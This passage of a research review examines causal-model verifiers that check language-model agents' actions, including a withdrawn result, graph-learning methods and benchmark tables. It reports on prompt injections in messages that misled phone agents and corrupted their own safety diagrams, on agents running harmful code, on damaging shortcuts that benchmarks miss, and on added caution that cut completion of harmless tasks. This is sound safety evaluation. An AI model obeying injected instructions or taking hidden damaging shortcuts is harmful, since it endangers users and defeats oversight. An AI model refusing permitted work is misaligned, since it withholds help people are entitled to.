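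However, misplaced interventions may not be the whole explanation. When Madapathi removed the penalty on arrows but left the latent version's handling of actions unchanged, that version's score also fell by about half, to 0.35. The penalty seems especially harmful when it removes arrows between variables that do not match the real ones. He did not run this variant on the 20-variable systems.

A check that works from screenshots or free text has to identify the variables itself, because nobody has listed them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that the internal states of systems such as Dreamer need not have any causal meaning. Some methods try to learn latent variables that match the real causes, but they have performed poorly outside simulations. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025)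 tested three of them on a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two polarising filters and a camera. The researchers controlled the three colour levels and the two filter angles, so they knew the true causes of every image. None of the methods recovered all five reliably. For one method, the average correlation between learned and true causes was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones.

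*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that adding a causal module to existing latent models makes their counterfactual predictions more consistent. Anchoring the latent variables is central to its training scheme. When Madapathi anchored the latent version by training it on the true states, its score improved to 0.52 on the 10-variable systems, but on the larger ones it scored 1.02, slightly worse than ignoring the action.

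### Which components matter

Madapathi removed or replaced parts of the per-variable model one at a time. The explicit do-operator, which sets the variable directly and skips its network, made almost no difference. When he instead passed the action's value to that network and let it learn to copy the value, the score on the 10-variable systems went from 0.25 to 0.26.

Removing unnecessary arrows helped more. Without the penalty that removes them, the score worsened from 0.25 to 0.30 on the 10-variable systems, and from 0.40 to 0.53 for two-variable actions on the 20-variable systems. Separate networks are useful even without a sparse graph. After 500 training steps, the model had not removed any arrows, but its prediction error was 2.5 to 5 times lower than that of the competing models. After 2,000 steps, it predicted better than any competing model did after 10,000.

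He also tried adding counterfactual data, which record what would have happened at a given step under a different action but the same noise. This improved the per-variable model's score from 0.41 to 0.33 on the 20-variable systems, but it did not help on the smaller ones and did not clearly help the competing models. An operator could not collect such data from a live service.

### A withdrawn claim

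An earlier version of Madapathi's paper reported a much larger benefit. In a single 10-variable system, AC-LSCM ran unsafe actions in 0.5% of cases, compared with 18.0% for a transformer. Madapathi withdrew this claim after he re-ran the experiments and found that neither the model nor the task worked as he had described.

The model had learned an empty graph. The true graph had exactly eight arrows, so the model's structural Hamming distance, which counts the arrows on which two graphs differ, was 8. The first version had treated this low number as a sign of accuracy. The re-runs produced an empty graph in every system and every run. Each arrow had started right at the cut-off for removal, and the penalties pushed all of them below it. The networks could partly compensate for a weakening arrow during training, so there was little pressure to keep it. With no arrows left, the model's predictions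 depended only on the action, not on the system's state.

A model like that could still do well because each candidate action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly. The planner only needed to predict that setting a variable to 2 makes it about 2. The unsafe values, from 1.6 to 2.5, were also outside the training range of −1.5 to 1.5, and the transformer handled them badly. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The other two rival models made no errors once he judged safety on predicted measurements instead of latent variables.

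The first version also found that the do-operator made no difference. In hindsight this was a warning sign, because the graph had no arrows for an intervention to cut. The corrected study reports a similar result, but this time because the networks learn to copy the action's value by themselves.

### Testing the test

The same mistake is easy to make elsewhere, because sparse graphs have few arrows to get wrong. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a standard test graph with 20 variables and 25 arrows. An empty graph gets 25 of the 400 possible entries wrong, an error of 6.25%, lower than that of every method in the study. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) guards against this by comparing each learned graph with a random one that has the same number of arrows.

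Simulated data can also contain accidental clues to the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that variables further down that order vary more in many common simulations. Some successful algorithms were in effect relying on this pattern, and a simple baseline did equally well. These algorithms failed when the researchers rescaled the variables to have equal variance. This clue should matter less in Madapathi's systems, where the direction of every arrow is known because it runs from one step to the next.

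His corrected study holds up much better against such checks. An empty graph would get 8 to 15 arrows wrong on the 10-variable systems, while the learned graph gets none wrong. The scoring scale also includes a planner that ignores the action. Anyone who builds a simulation check could also delete every arrow from the model and rerun the benchmark. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark does not measure whether the model can predict indirect effects.

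### Earlier causal models in reinforcement learning

AC-LSCM builds on older work in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduced simple worlds of blocks and coloured objects with adjustable causal graphs. Models with a separate module for each object handled larger graphs and longer chains of effects better than models with one undivided network. But good predictions often did not lead to good decisions. In the block world, most models predicted reasonably well but chose actions only slightly better than random ones, especially with more objects. Madapathi's results show a milder form of this gap. Predictions improved in every comparison, but the gain in safety for single-variable actions was small and uncertain.

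Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, tested each arrow in a causal graph by predicting a variable's next value with and without the possible cause, given everything else. They kept the arrow if the cause improved the prediction by more than a set amount. They then moved objects to positions absent from the training data. The accuracy of models without a causal graph fell by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments, because they had learned to rely on irrelevant details, while the causal model stayed about as accurate as before.

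In a simulated robot task, Wang and colleagues used 1.8 million recorded steps and got 90.2% of the 552 possible causal arrows right, leaving about 54 errors. Madapathi's model made no errors on its small systems after 10,000 steps, but this reflects how easy those systems are more than progress since 2022. Later work, such as *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), continued to test causal models on unseen states in similar simulated environments.

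### How far the systems are from a live service

Madapathi describes his test as the setting most favourable to his model. The systems follow the same kind of equations that AC-LSCM assumes, with every variable measured and every effect arriving exactly one step after its cause. The training data are also free of confounding because the actions in them are random. A live service could easily break the one-step condition. If its logs record one measurement per minute and a restart affects other services within seconds, cause and effect appear in the same record, and a model that only represents effects from one step to the next may miss the link or put it in the wrong place.

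The study is also small, with seven systems and three training runs per model in the main comparison. Madapathi did not tune the competing models for the new task, so better settings might narrow the gaps. He has published the code and the results of each run, so others can check this.

These tests involved no language model. The program that generated the episodes supplied each candidate action as a list of variables and exact values, whereas an agent produces a tool call or a written plan. Madapathi says the most important next step is to extract the variables and candidate actions from an agent's tool calls.

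## Tests inside working language-model agents

CIVeX and Madapathi's planner checked actions that no language model had proposed. In five other studies, a language model proposes the actions and a causal model is used alongside it. In most of these studies, the causal model has much less control over the agent than CIVeX does.

### Vetoing, reranking and informing

A causal model can veto an agent's actions, rerank them, or inform the language model that proposes them. In a veto, the surrounding software blocks any action that fails the check, whatever the language model replies. Reranking changes how likely the agent is to choose each candidate action. To inform the language model, the software adds the causal model's graph or predictions to the prompt, but they may not affect what the language model chooses. For the faulty service, a veto would block the restart, reranking would make it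 less likely, and informing would add a line to the prompt saying that restarts lower the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

CIVeX can block an action. Causal Compose comes close to this by sending actions that fail its check back for revision, but Song and Cai do not say whether the revised action has to pass the same check.

Fu, Ding and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions*, use a weaker form of revision. Their agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Before each move, the software compares the proposed action with three alternatives: doing nothing, doing the opposite, and doing something random. It works out the immediate reward r for the proposed action and r' for each alternative, using a copy of the game to try the alternatives. The score is the average over the alternatives of:

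σ(r − r') = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r'))

Suppose the random action earns a reward of 1, and the proposed action and the other two alternatives earn nothing. The score is then (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.27)/3, or about 0.42. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the language model is given the comparison and proposes an action again, and the agent carries out this second proposal without testing it. When no option earns anything, the score is exactly 0.5, so the model has to propose again even though the software found no better action. The comparison also leaves out later rewards, so it would miss damage that appears a step or two afterwards, as in the database migration.

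*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) reranks a language model's proposed actions in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. The language model proposes several actions with a probability for each. CausalPlan takes a weighted average of each probability and a causal score, converts the averages into new probabilities with a softmax function, and samples one action from them.

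Reranking of this kind can leave a bad action with a substantial chance of running. Suppose a language model gives a restart a probability of 70% and waiting 30%, the causal scores are 0 for the restart and 1 for waiting, and both sources have equal weight. The averages are 0.35 and 0.65, and after the softmax the agent would still restart the service 43% of the time. CausalPlan uses the causal scores alone only if the language model proposes no permitted action, in which case it picks the permitted action with the highest score.

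CausalPlan's score also measures something different from an intervention check. The arrows in its graph run from the current state and the previous action to the next action, and the system learns them from recorded play. The graph therefore describes what the recorded players tended to do in each situation, not what happened afterwards. Imitating those decisions works well only if they were good ones. If CausalPlan were trained on the restart logs, it would learn that engineers usually restart the service after a transient fault, and it might favour doing the same, although the restart does harm.

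The other two systems give the language model information. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2025) trains a causal simulator that the language model can query while it plans. The simulator takes an image of the surroundings and an action described in words, and returns a description of the predicted next state.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the language model draw a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with separate node types for the agent's decisions, its objectives and outside factors. Software adds a text version of the diagram to the prompt, and the language model can update the diagram after each step.

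### Success rates with Causal Compose

Song and Cai tested Causal Compose on benchmarks that other groups had built, which is unusual in work on intervention checks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. In tau-bench, an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline using the business's software tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version of the agent completed.

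| World model given to the agent | ALFWorld | tau-bench retail | tau-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Past sequences of events | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Correlations | 35.07 | 43.94 | 21.86 |
| True causal graph | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| Causal model without intervention | – | 23.81 | 13.66 |
| "FCC", no constraint verb | – | 48.57 | 27.81 |
| "FCC", full prompt | – | 54.29 | 38.57 |
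| Causal Compose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

Causal Compose has the highest score in every column. It scores higher than an agent with no world model by about 8 points on ALFWorld, 17 on retail and 21 on airline.

These gains are uncertain because the agents were tested on few tasks. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so the difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of about 6 points if their results are independent. Song and Cai do not give the number of tau-bench tasks, but many of the scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, such as 38.10% (8/21) and 52.38% (11/21). With 21 tasks, the standard error of the difference on retail would be about 15 points, almost as large as the gain. Causal Compose's scores do not match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 or 134, so they may be averages over several runs.

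None of these scores has a confidence interval, and Song and Cai describe agent results without one as diagnostic comparisons. They also do not name the language model, so it is hard to judge whether a stronger agent would gain as much.

Gains on two other benchmarks were smaller. On APIBank, which tests the use of software interfaces, the success rate rose from 3.61% with the sequence model to 5.67% with the true graph. That is a relative gain of 57%, but the percentages are consistent with just four more successful tasks, 11 instead of 7 out of 194. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the score rose from 14.80 to 17.67, and the number of calls to the language model fell by 42%.

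### Separating the causal content from the prompt

In these results, the best test of whether causal information helps is the comparison between the agent with the true causal graph and the agent with correlations. The agent with the true graph did better on all three sets of tasks, by 7.5 points on ALFWorld, 8.4 on retail and 2.0 on airline. This is some evidence that causal information is more useful than correlations. However, the agent with the true graph completed 57 tasks on ALFWorld, only one more than the agent with no world model. On airline, the agent with the non-causal sequence model beat the one with the true graph by almost 10 points.

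Causal Compose also outperformed the agent with the true graph by 15 points on airline. A learned graph cannot be more accurate than the true one, so this lead must come from how the agent uses the graph or from chance.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter a lot. Song and Cai do not explain the abbreviation "FCC", but judging by their names, the two variants differ only in whether the prompt includes a verb that presents the graph as a constraint. With the full prompt, the agent did almost as well as Causal Compose. Without the verb, it scored about 6 points lower on retail and 11 lower on airline. The drop on airline is half of Causal Compose's gain there over having no world model.

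In a separate tau-bench test, Song and Cai highlighted the agent's current goal in the prompt and left the causal graphs unchanged. Success rose from 45% to 75% for the agent with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for the agent with a learned graph, so the more accurate graph gave an advantage only after the change. Song and Cai conclude that causal information helps when the agent can readily act on it. This is plausible, but they report no result for an agent with the highlighted goal and no graph, which might have improved just as much.

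The agent completed fewer tasks with the causal model but no intervention component than it did with no world model. On retail it scored 23.81%, which would be 5 of 21 tasks, compared with 8 without a world model. Chance could explain a difference of three tasks, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simply adding a causal graph to an agent's prompt.

Two further variants come closer to isolating the control step, the part of Causal Compose most like a verifier. Both had a hand-written task structure, and their names suggest that only one used control. The variant with control did not do consistently better. Its success rate was lower on ALFWorld (42.54% versus 45.52%) and airline (14.29% versus 19.05%), but higher on retail (47.62% versus 38.10%).

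Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the causal part more cleanly by adding the components of CausalPlan one at a time. They did this in one Overcooked kitchen, with Llama-8B as the language model.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| One prompt for analysis and planning | 110.7 |
| Separate prompts for analysis and planning | 121.3 |
| Separate prompts and reranking | 141.3 |
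| Separate prompts, reranking and fallback action | 150.7 |

About a quarter of the total improvement came from splitting the prompt, and half came from reranking. The paper states that reranking improved on the two-prompt agent by 27%, but the improvement calculated from the scores is 16%. The 27% figure roughly matches the gain over the one-prompt agent, so it includes the effect of splitting the prompt.

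Across all kitchens and partners, CausalPlan raised the average score by 29% for Qwen-14B and 22% for Llama-70B. The Llama-70B version scored higher than five agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the five kitchens. It came third in the simplest kitchen, where Nguyen and colleagues think the task needs no causal knowledge.

Fu and colleagues' agent tests each action against alternatives and also has the language model write a causal graph of the current situation, which goes into the prompt. Its score is an average success rate over 22 achievements that penalises uneven performance. The agent scored 15.6% with neither component, 16.4% with the action test alone, 17.8% with the graph alone and 20.4% with both. The gain from the action test alone was smaller than the variation between runs of the basic agent.

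These scores are for agents trained for a million steps in the game. The earlier causal method in *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) reached 18.9% after the same amount of training. Two methods without a causal model scored higher than Fu and colleagues' method. Achievement Distillation reached 21.8% with the same amount of training, and SPRING, which draws on prior knowledge of the game, reached 27.3% without any training in the game.

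### How well the causal models predict

Causal models do better in separate tests of the predictions than in the task scores. Song and Cai built a synthetic system with a hidden confounder whose strength they could adjust. With no confounding, the sequence model's mean squared error was 0.043, close to the causal model's 0.040. At full strength, the sequence model's error rose to 16.309, while the causal model's stayed at 0.040.

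The gap between the two models grew from 1.26 to 4.76 as they predicted further ahead. In another test, it shrank from 0.254 to 0.132 as the observed action became more informative about the hidden confounder. Both results agree with the theory.

The effect of longer causal chains is less clear. The gap was 3.39 at a depth of 1 and 4.24 at a depth of 8, but it went up and down in between. If depth had no effect, an upward trend at least this strong would still appear in six measurements about 15% of the time.

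These error comparisons used a causal model with the true structure, so they show how much error a correct causal model can avoid. Song and Cai did not measure how much hidden confounding exists in ALFWorld or tau-bench. Their agents may have improved for a simpler reason, such as a reminder that payment has to come before shipping. A fixed list of prerequisites could provide the same reminder.

Gkountouras and colleagues compared their causal simulator with a language model that predicted the next state directly, using a simulated kitchen and a small grid with cars and traffic lights. The table shows how often each was right.

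| Steps ahead | Grid, simulator | Grid, language model | Kitchen, simulator | Kitchen, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 39.1% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 8.5% | 63.0% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 0.5% | – | – |

The language model was a small version of Llama 3 with two relevant examples in its prompt, while the grid simulator had learned from a million images. The comparison shows the value of training in the environment but can't show the value of causal structure, because it includes no trained simulator without that structure. With only 15,000 training images, the simulator's internal variables matched the true causes much less closely, with an R² of 0.60 instead of 0.99. The training actions were also random, as in Madapathi's systems, so there was little confounding for a causal model to correct.

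The averages do not show that the simulator was weak on at least one type of action. When the action was to pick up an object in the kitchen, the simulator predicted the result correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 69% for the language model. An operator would need to know the accuracy for each type of action before relying on such a simulator as a check.

Gkountouras and colleagues report that, in planning tests, the agent with the simulator outperformed agents that relied on a language model alone, especially on longer plans. They describe their environments as relatively simple.

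### Harmful tasks refused

Of the five studies, only the one by Hahm and colleagues measures how often an agent refuses harmful tasks. Their largest test uses RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 4,050 cases in which an agent receives harmful code or a request to write some. The table shows how often the agent ran the code and the harm occurred.

| Language model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal diagram |
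|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.1% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.4% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.4% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The diagram reduced harm for every model, and with this many cases the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. Between a third and a half of the harmful cases still succeeded. These models date from 2024, so current agents may behave quite differently.

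Hahm and colleagues also tested agents that operate a phone. With GPT-4o, the agent refused 80% of the high-risk tasks, compared with about 26% under a safety prompt. Most of the gain depended on updating the diagram during the task, since the agent refused only 37% with a fixed diagram. In one task, a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about a planned theft. A diagram the agent draws before opening the messages cannot include this risk. On RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible from the start, updating the diagram barely changed the refusal rate.

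With the added caution, GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14 percentage points fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because the agents asked for permission before reading text messages. The method also roughly tripled the cost of each action.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the diagram's causal structure. Hahm and colleagues did not compare the diagram with an equally detailed list of risks without arrows, and the prompt that accompanies the diagram also tells the agent to anticipate outcomes and act more safely.

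A diagram that the agent maintains itself is also a poor independent check. In ten phone tasks containing prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts that the agent reads), the diagram increased the number of attacks the agent resisted from one to seven with GPT-4o and from seven to ten with Claude. With Gemini the agent resisted only one attack, and with Qwen the diagram made no difference. The hidden instructions sometimes led these last two models to add incorrect nodes to the diagram, so the same text could mislead the agent and corrupt the diagram meant to check it.

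### What task success can show about a verifier

The other four studies mainly measure completed tasks, game scores or accurate predictions. Nguyen and colleagues also counted causally invalid actions in one kitchen, such as putting an onion in a pot before picking it up, and found fewer with CausalPlan. These actions fail because they are impossible, but a verifier is most needed for actions that succeed and cause damage.

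Task success can fall when a verifier works correctly. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, but in 12 of those it takes a shortcut that damages something the benchmark does not check. A perfect verifier blocks all 12 shortcuts, and the agent finds a safe alternative in 5 of those tasks, so it now completes 53. If a better prompt without a verifier instead raises the number of completed tasks to 70 and leaves the share of shortcuts unchanged, task success improves but the number of damaging shortcuts rises to 14.

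| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with hidden damage |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 60 | 12 |
| Perfect verifier | 53 | 0 |
| Better prompt, no verifier | 70 | 14 |

The verifier would rank last on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks. Such a benchmark would also give a verifier credit for catching a forgotten prerequisite, even if that verifier allowed every harmful action.

Task success is better evidence of how much necessary work a verifier blocks. If an agent completes as many tasks with a verifier as without one, the verifier is probably not blocking much. Causal Compose does well on task success, though on retail it averaged 16.8 language-model calls per run, compared with 15.8 for the sequence model, and the cost rose from $0.0112 to $0.0119.

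To measure the benefit, a tester would have to record the verdict on every proposed action, run each action in a copy of the environment, and examine the whole resulting state for damage. This would give the rate of false executions and the rate at which the verifier blocks good actions. None of the five studies reports both rates. Fu and colleagues already copy the game before each move to try out alternatives, so the method is practical at least in simulated environments.

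## Where the causal graph comes from, and what a wrong one does

CIVeX's 5% limit on harmful executions holds only if the committed graph is correct. The restart example shows how the check fails when the graph is wrong.

### The restart with its hidden cause left out

Suppose the logs record restarts and recoveries but not the kind of fault. Suppose also that whoever draws the committed graph doesn't know that engineers treat the two kinds differently. The graph then has one arrow, from restart to recovery, and no hidden-confounder edge. Under this graph there is nothing to adjust for, so the effect counts as identifiable and the estimate is the raw comparison:

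340/500 − 210/500 = 0.68 − 0.42 = +0.26

The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/500 + 0.42 × 0.58/500), or about 3 points, so the lower confidence bound is about +21 points. This is above the utility threshold of 0, and the stated cost of 0.02 is within the risk threshold. CIVeX therefore returns EXECUTE, even though the action lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points. If the agent restarts the service at each of the next 1,000 faults, about 500 will end in recovery, compared with about 600 without restarts.

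The certificate would look sound. An auditor who repeated the calculation on the same genuine data would also get +26 and +21, because the only mistake is an edge missing from the graph.

More data usually makes a statistical safeguard more reliable, but here it does the opposite.

| Logged faults | Average estimate | Average lower bound | Chance of EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +26 | +4 | 61% |
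| 100 | +26 | +10 | 86% |
| 1,000 | +26 | +21 | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | +26 | +25.5 | Over 99.9% |

The true effect is −10 points in every row. With few logs, the check sometimes rejects the restart because the bound is wide, but with many logs it wrongly approves the restart almost every time.

No test on the logs can distinguish the one-arrow graph from a graph with a hidden common cause, because both can reproduce any record of restarts and recoveries exactly.

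### Declaring a possible hidden cause

If the person drawing the graph adds a hidden-confounder edge between restart and recovery, the effect of restart on recovery is no longer identifiable. CIVeX then withholds EXECUTE and requests an experiment, even though the data have not changed. The person only needs to know that there may be a hidden cause, not what it is or how strong it is.

But one can imagine an unmeasured common cause for almost any action. An operator who added the edge everywhere would never get an EXECUTE verdict from logs alone and would need an experiment for every useful action.

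### CIVeX's wrong-graph test

Rovai tested CIVeX with altered graphs on 750 moderately confounded cases per setting. He removed some of the measured confounders from the committed graph and, each time, added a hidden-confounder edge between the action and the outcome.

| Share of confounders removed | False executions | Correct executions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 32.4% | +2.28 |
| 25% | 0% | 32.4% | +2.28 |
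| 50% | 0% | 17.9% | +1.84 |
| 100% | 0% | 17.9% | +1.84 |

The rows probably match in pairs because each case has only a few confounders. Removing 25% of two confounders may round down to none, and once there is one hidden-confounder edge, removing more confounders makes no difference.

Rovai presents this as evidence of robustness to a wrong graph, but the altered graphs, unlike the restart graph, declare that a variable has been omitted. CIVeX's rules forbid execution based on logs once that edge is present, so the remaining executions had to come from the benchmark's unbiased experiments. The test measures how many correct executions are lost when an omission is declared, which is nearly half. It does not measure the harm from an undeclared error.

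To measure that, Rovai would have needed to remove the confounders without adding the edge. Even then, his moderate cases would be too easy, because the policy gate, which uses the raw association, makes no false executions on them. In the adversarial regime, the same gate wrongly approved harmful actions in 28.3% of all cases. CIVeX with an undeclared confounder would rely on much the same association, so its error rate could be roughly as high.

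### Graphs drawn by experts

Rovai suggests that operators start with a graph from domain experts, supported by earlier randomised trials where these exist. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) collects several recent expert graphs that show how much work this takes. Researchers built a graph of how COVID-19 affects breathing, with 11 variables and 20 arrows, in repeated sessions with 7 to 12 specialists. For a study of bus delays in Sweden, experts listed some arrows that must exist and some that cannot, but did not produce a complete graph.

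Experts also disagree about causal graphs. Five experts separately drew graphs of Alzheimer's disease, and the graphs differed substantially. The researchers combined them by keeping every arrow that at least two experts had drawn, which gave 19 arrows among 11 variables.

A two-vote rule is risky for an intervention check, though reasonable for summarising opinion, because leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. If only one of five engineers knows that colleagues restart the service mainly during transient faults, the rule removes an important confounder. One vote should be enough to keep a hidden-confounder edge.

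It is hard to say how accurate such graphs are. Srivastava and colleagues treat the experts' consensus as correct when scoring other methods, so their results cannot reveal the experts' mistakes.

### Graphs learned from data

Causal discovery algorithms estimate the graph from recorded data. The PC algorithm, a standard one, starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated among cases that have the same values for some set of other variables. Finally, it gives the remaining links a direction where the pattern of associations allows.

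The pattern of independences in the data often fits more than one graph. Suppose disk errors cause slow responses, and slow responses lead engineers to restart a server. Disk errors and restarts are then associated overall, but not among cases with equally slow responses. The same pattern would appear in the logs if slow responses caused both the disk errors and the restarts, or if restarts caused slow responses and slow responses caused disk errors. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and observational data are not enough to distinguish them without further assumptions. With only two variables, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, X → Y and Y → X fit equally well. An agent's operator can settle some of these cases with timestamps, since a restart cannot cause a fault that began before it.

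The algorithm also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables appear unrelated only because of the graph's structure, never because influences cancel out. Suppose the engineers in the restart example restarted the service in 58.3% of transient faults and 41.7% of persistent ones. Recovery would then be 55% with or without a restart, because the harm from restarting would exactly offset the easier mix of faults. The PC algorithm would delete the arrow from restart to recovery, even with the kind of fault in the logs, and miss a 10-point harm. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can cause the same error. At restart rates of 60% and 40%, the gap in recovery is 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 1,000 faults. Automatic controls can produce the same effect by design. If a service adds servers whenever traffic rises, its response time may stay constant,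 and traffic will seem to have no influence on it.

The third difficulty is hidden causes, which the PC algorithm assumes do not exist. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for them and can mark pairs of variables that may share one. Given data on only restarts and recoveries, FCI would show that the two are associated but not why. The operator would learn no more from this than from a declared hidden-confounder edge.

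Srivastava and colleagues compared several methods on the four expert graphs, mostly with data simulated from those graphs. Their measure is F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct and the share of true arrows that are drawn. It is 1 for a perfect graph and 0 for one with no correct arrows.

| Method | COVID-19, breathing | Alzheimer's | Swedish buses | COVID-19, complications |
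|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Best method using data alone | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Language model alone | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC algorithm with the language model's draft | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

In the combined method, the algorithm may add arrows to the language model's draft but may not remove any. This did better than the algorithm or the language model alone on all four graphs. On the breathing graph, it found 80% of the 20 true arrows, but 36% of the arrows it drew were false, so it missed about 4 true arrows and drew about 9 false ones. On the graph of complications, which has 63 variables and 138 arrows, every method failed. A production system can easily have more than 63 relevant variables.

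### Graphs written by language models

An operator could also ask a language model for the whole graph. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) took every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs and asked 12 openly available models whether one variable directly causes the other.

The models drew far too many arrows. They labeled 40.0% of the purely indirect links as direct. They also accepted 36.0% of the true arrows when asked about them in reverse, and drew an arrow for 28.2% of the other pairs that had none. In most of the indirect and reversed errors, the model stated at least 80% confidence. Agreement between prompts or between models was a somewhat better guide than stated confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

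Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The larger models averaged an F1 of 0.68 on a small medical graph called Asia, but 0.10 on an industrial coal gasifier and 0.03 on a medical network of 186 variables with coded names. On the coded network, fewer than 2 in 100 of the arrows they drew were correct. Internal services, with their private names and local conventions, are probably more like the coded network than like Asia. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so bigger commercial models may do better.

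The success on Asia comes partly from memorization. The graph has been a standard example since long before language models existed. Srivastava and colleagues found that a model such as GPT-4 could list every arrow in Asia given only the graph's name and variables, but could not do this for any of their four newer graphs. One method using a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on the similarly sized Alzheimer's graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a small GPT-5 model recited Asia almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other networks.

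Memory does not explain every good result. *DMCD* (2026), which presents a hybrid method, probed its language model for knowledge of the benchmark papers and found no evidence that memorised graphs explained the method's performance. *IGDA* (2025) tested a language-model agent that builds a graph step by step, and the agent also did well on a brain graph published after its model's training ended. Both results suggest that a model can reason from the meaning of variable names, though this helps only where the names carry the relevant meaning.

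A model may also produce a graph when it has no evidence for one. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) describes a test in which models received posts about two hurricanes. The posts were chosen because they contained no relevant information. GPT-5.5 still produced graphs that partly matched the reference, with F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.41, so it must have relied on general knowledge of hurricanes. Grok 4.3 declined to draw a graph for one of the two hurricanes. Similarly, an agent asked to draw a graph from incident reports could return causal links that hold for most services, and an operator could mistake them for findings about their own service.

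For an intervention check, the kind of error matters more than the F1 score. An extra arrow from an earlier condition to the restart usually does little damage, because the regression just adjusts for one unnecessary variable. A reversed arrow is much worse. If a restart works by freeing memory, but the model draws the arrow from memory use to the restart, the check adjusts for memory use after the restart and removes the effect it should measure.

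Kumar and colleagues' models judged only variables already on a list, so neither the extra arrows nor the high recall protects against hidden confounders. A language model may be better used to suggest what the list is missing. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the details of published health studies and asked each for three possible unmeasured confounders. All four made plausible suggestions, though the study did not establish whether any of the suggested confounders biased the results. Even unreliable suggestions could be worthwhile for a check, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary experiment, while a confounder nobody thinks of leads to the +21 bound above.

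### Graphs tested by acting

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language-model agents use experiments, which can settle questions that logs cannot. For each task, the program generates a hidden structural causal model with three to seven variables, so the agent cannot know it in advance. The agent sees a few past measurements of a crystal and can change some of its properties to see what happens. It then predicts the resonance frequency of another crystal governed by the same equations and gives the causal graph it has inferred.

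On six-variable tasks, GPT-5.2 predicted the final crystal's frequency correctly 92% of the time from observation alone, but its causal graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy was 80% and its F1 was 0.80. The agent can predict well with a poor graph here because it only observes the final crystal and does not change it, so association is enough. An operator who judged the graphs by predictive accuracy would have chosen the worse graphs, which came from observation alone.

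Hidden influences also made the graphs less accurate. With GPT-5-mini on four-variable tasks, an unobserved disturbance that did not directly affect the frequency lowered the graphs' F1 from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70, but the share of correct predictions stayed about the same.

Agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused. Most failed runs ended with a model that contradicted the agent's own data. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare its model with the data before answering, accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, but with at most 50 tasks per setting, that gain could be due to chance. The comparison would not have caught the wrong restart graph, because that graph fits its logs perfectly.

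Some "experiments" in this literature are not run on a real system. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), the agent intervenes by questioning a language model with fixed weights. This can reveal what the model has already learned, but not how the engineers at one company decide when to restart a server.

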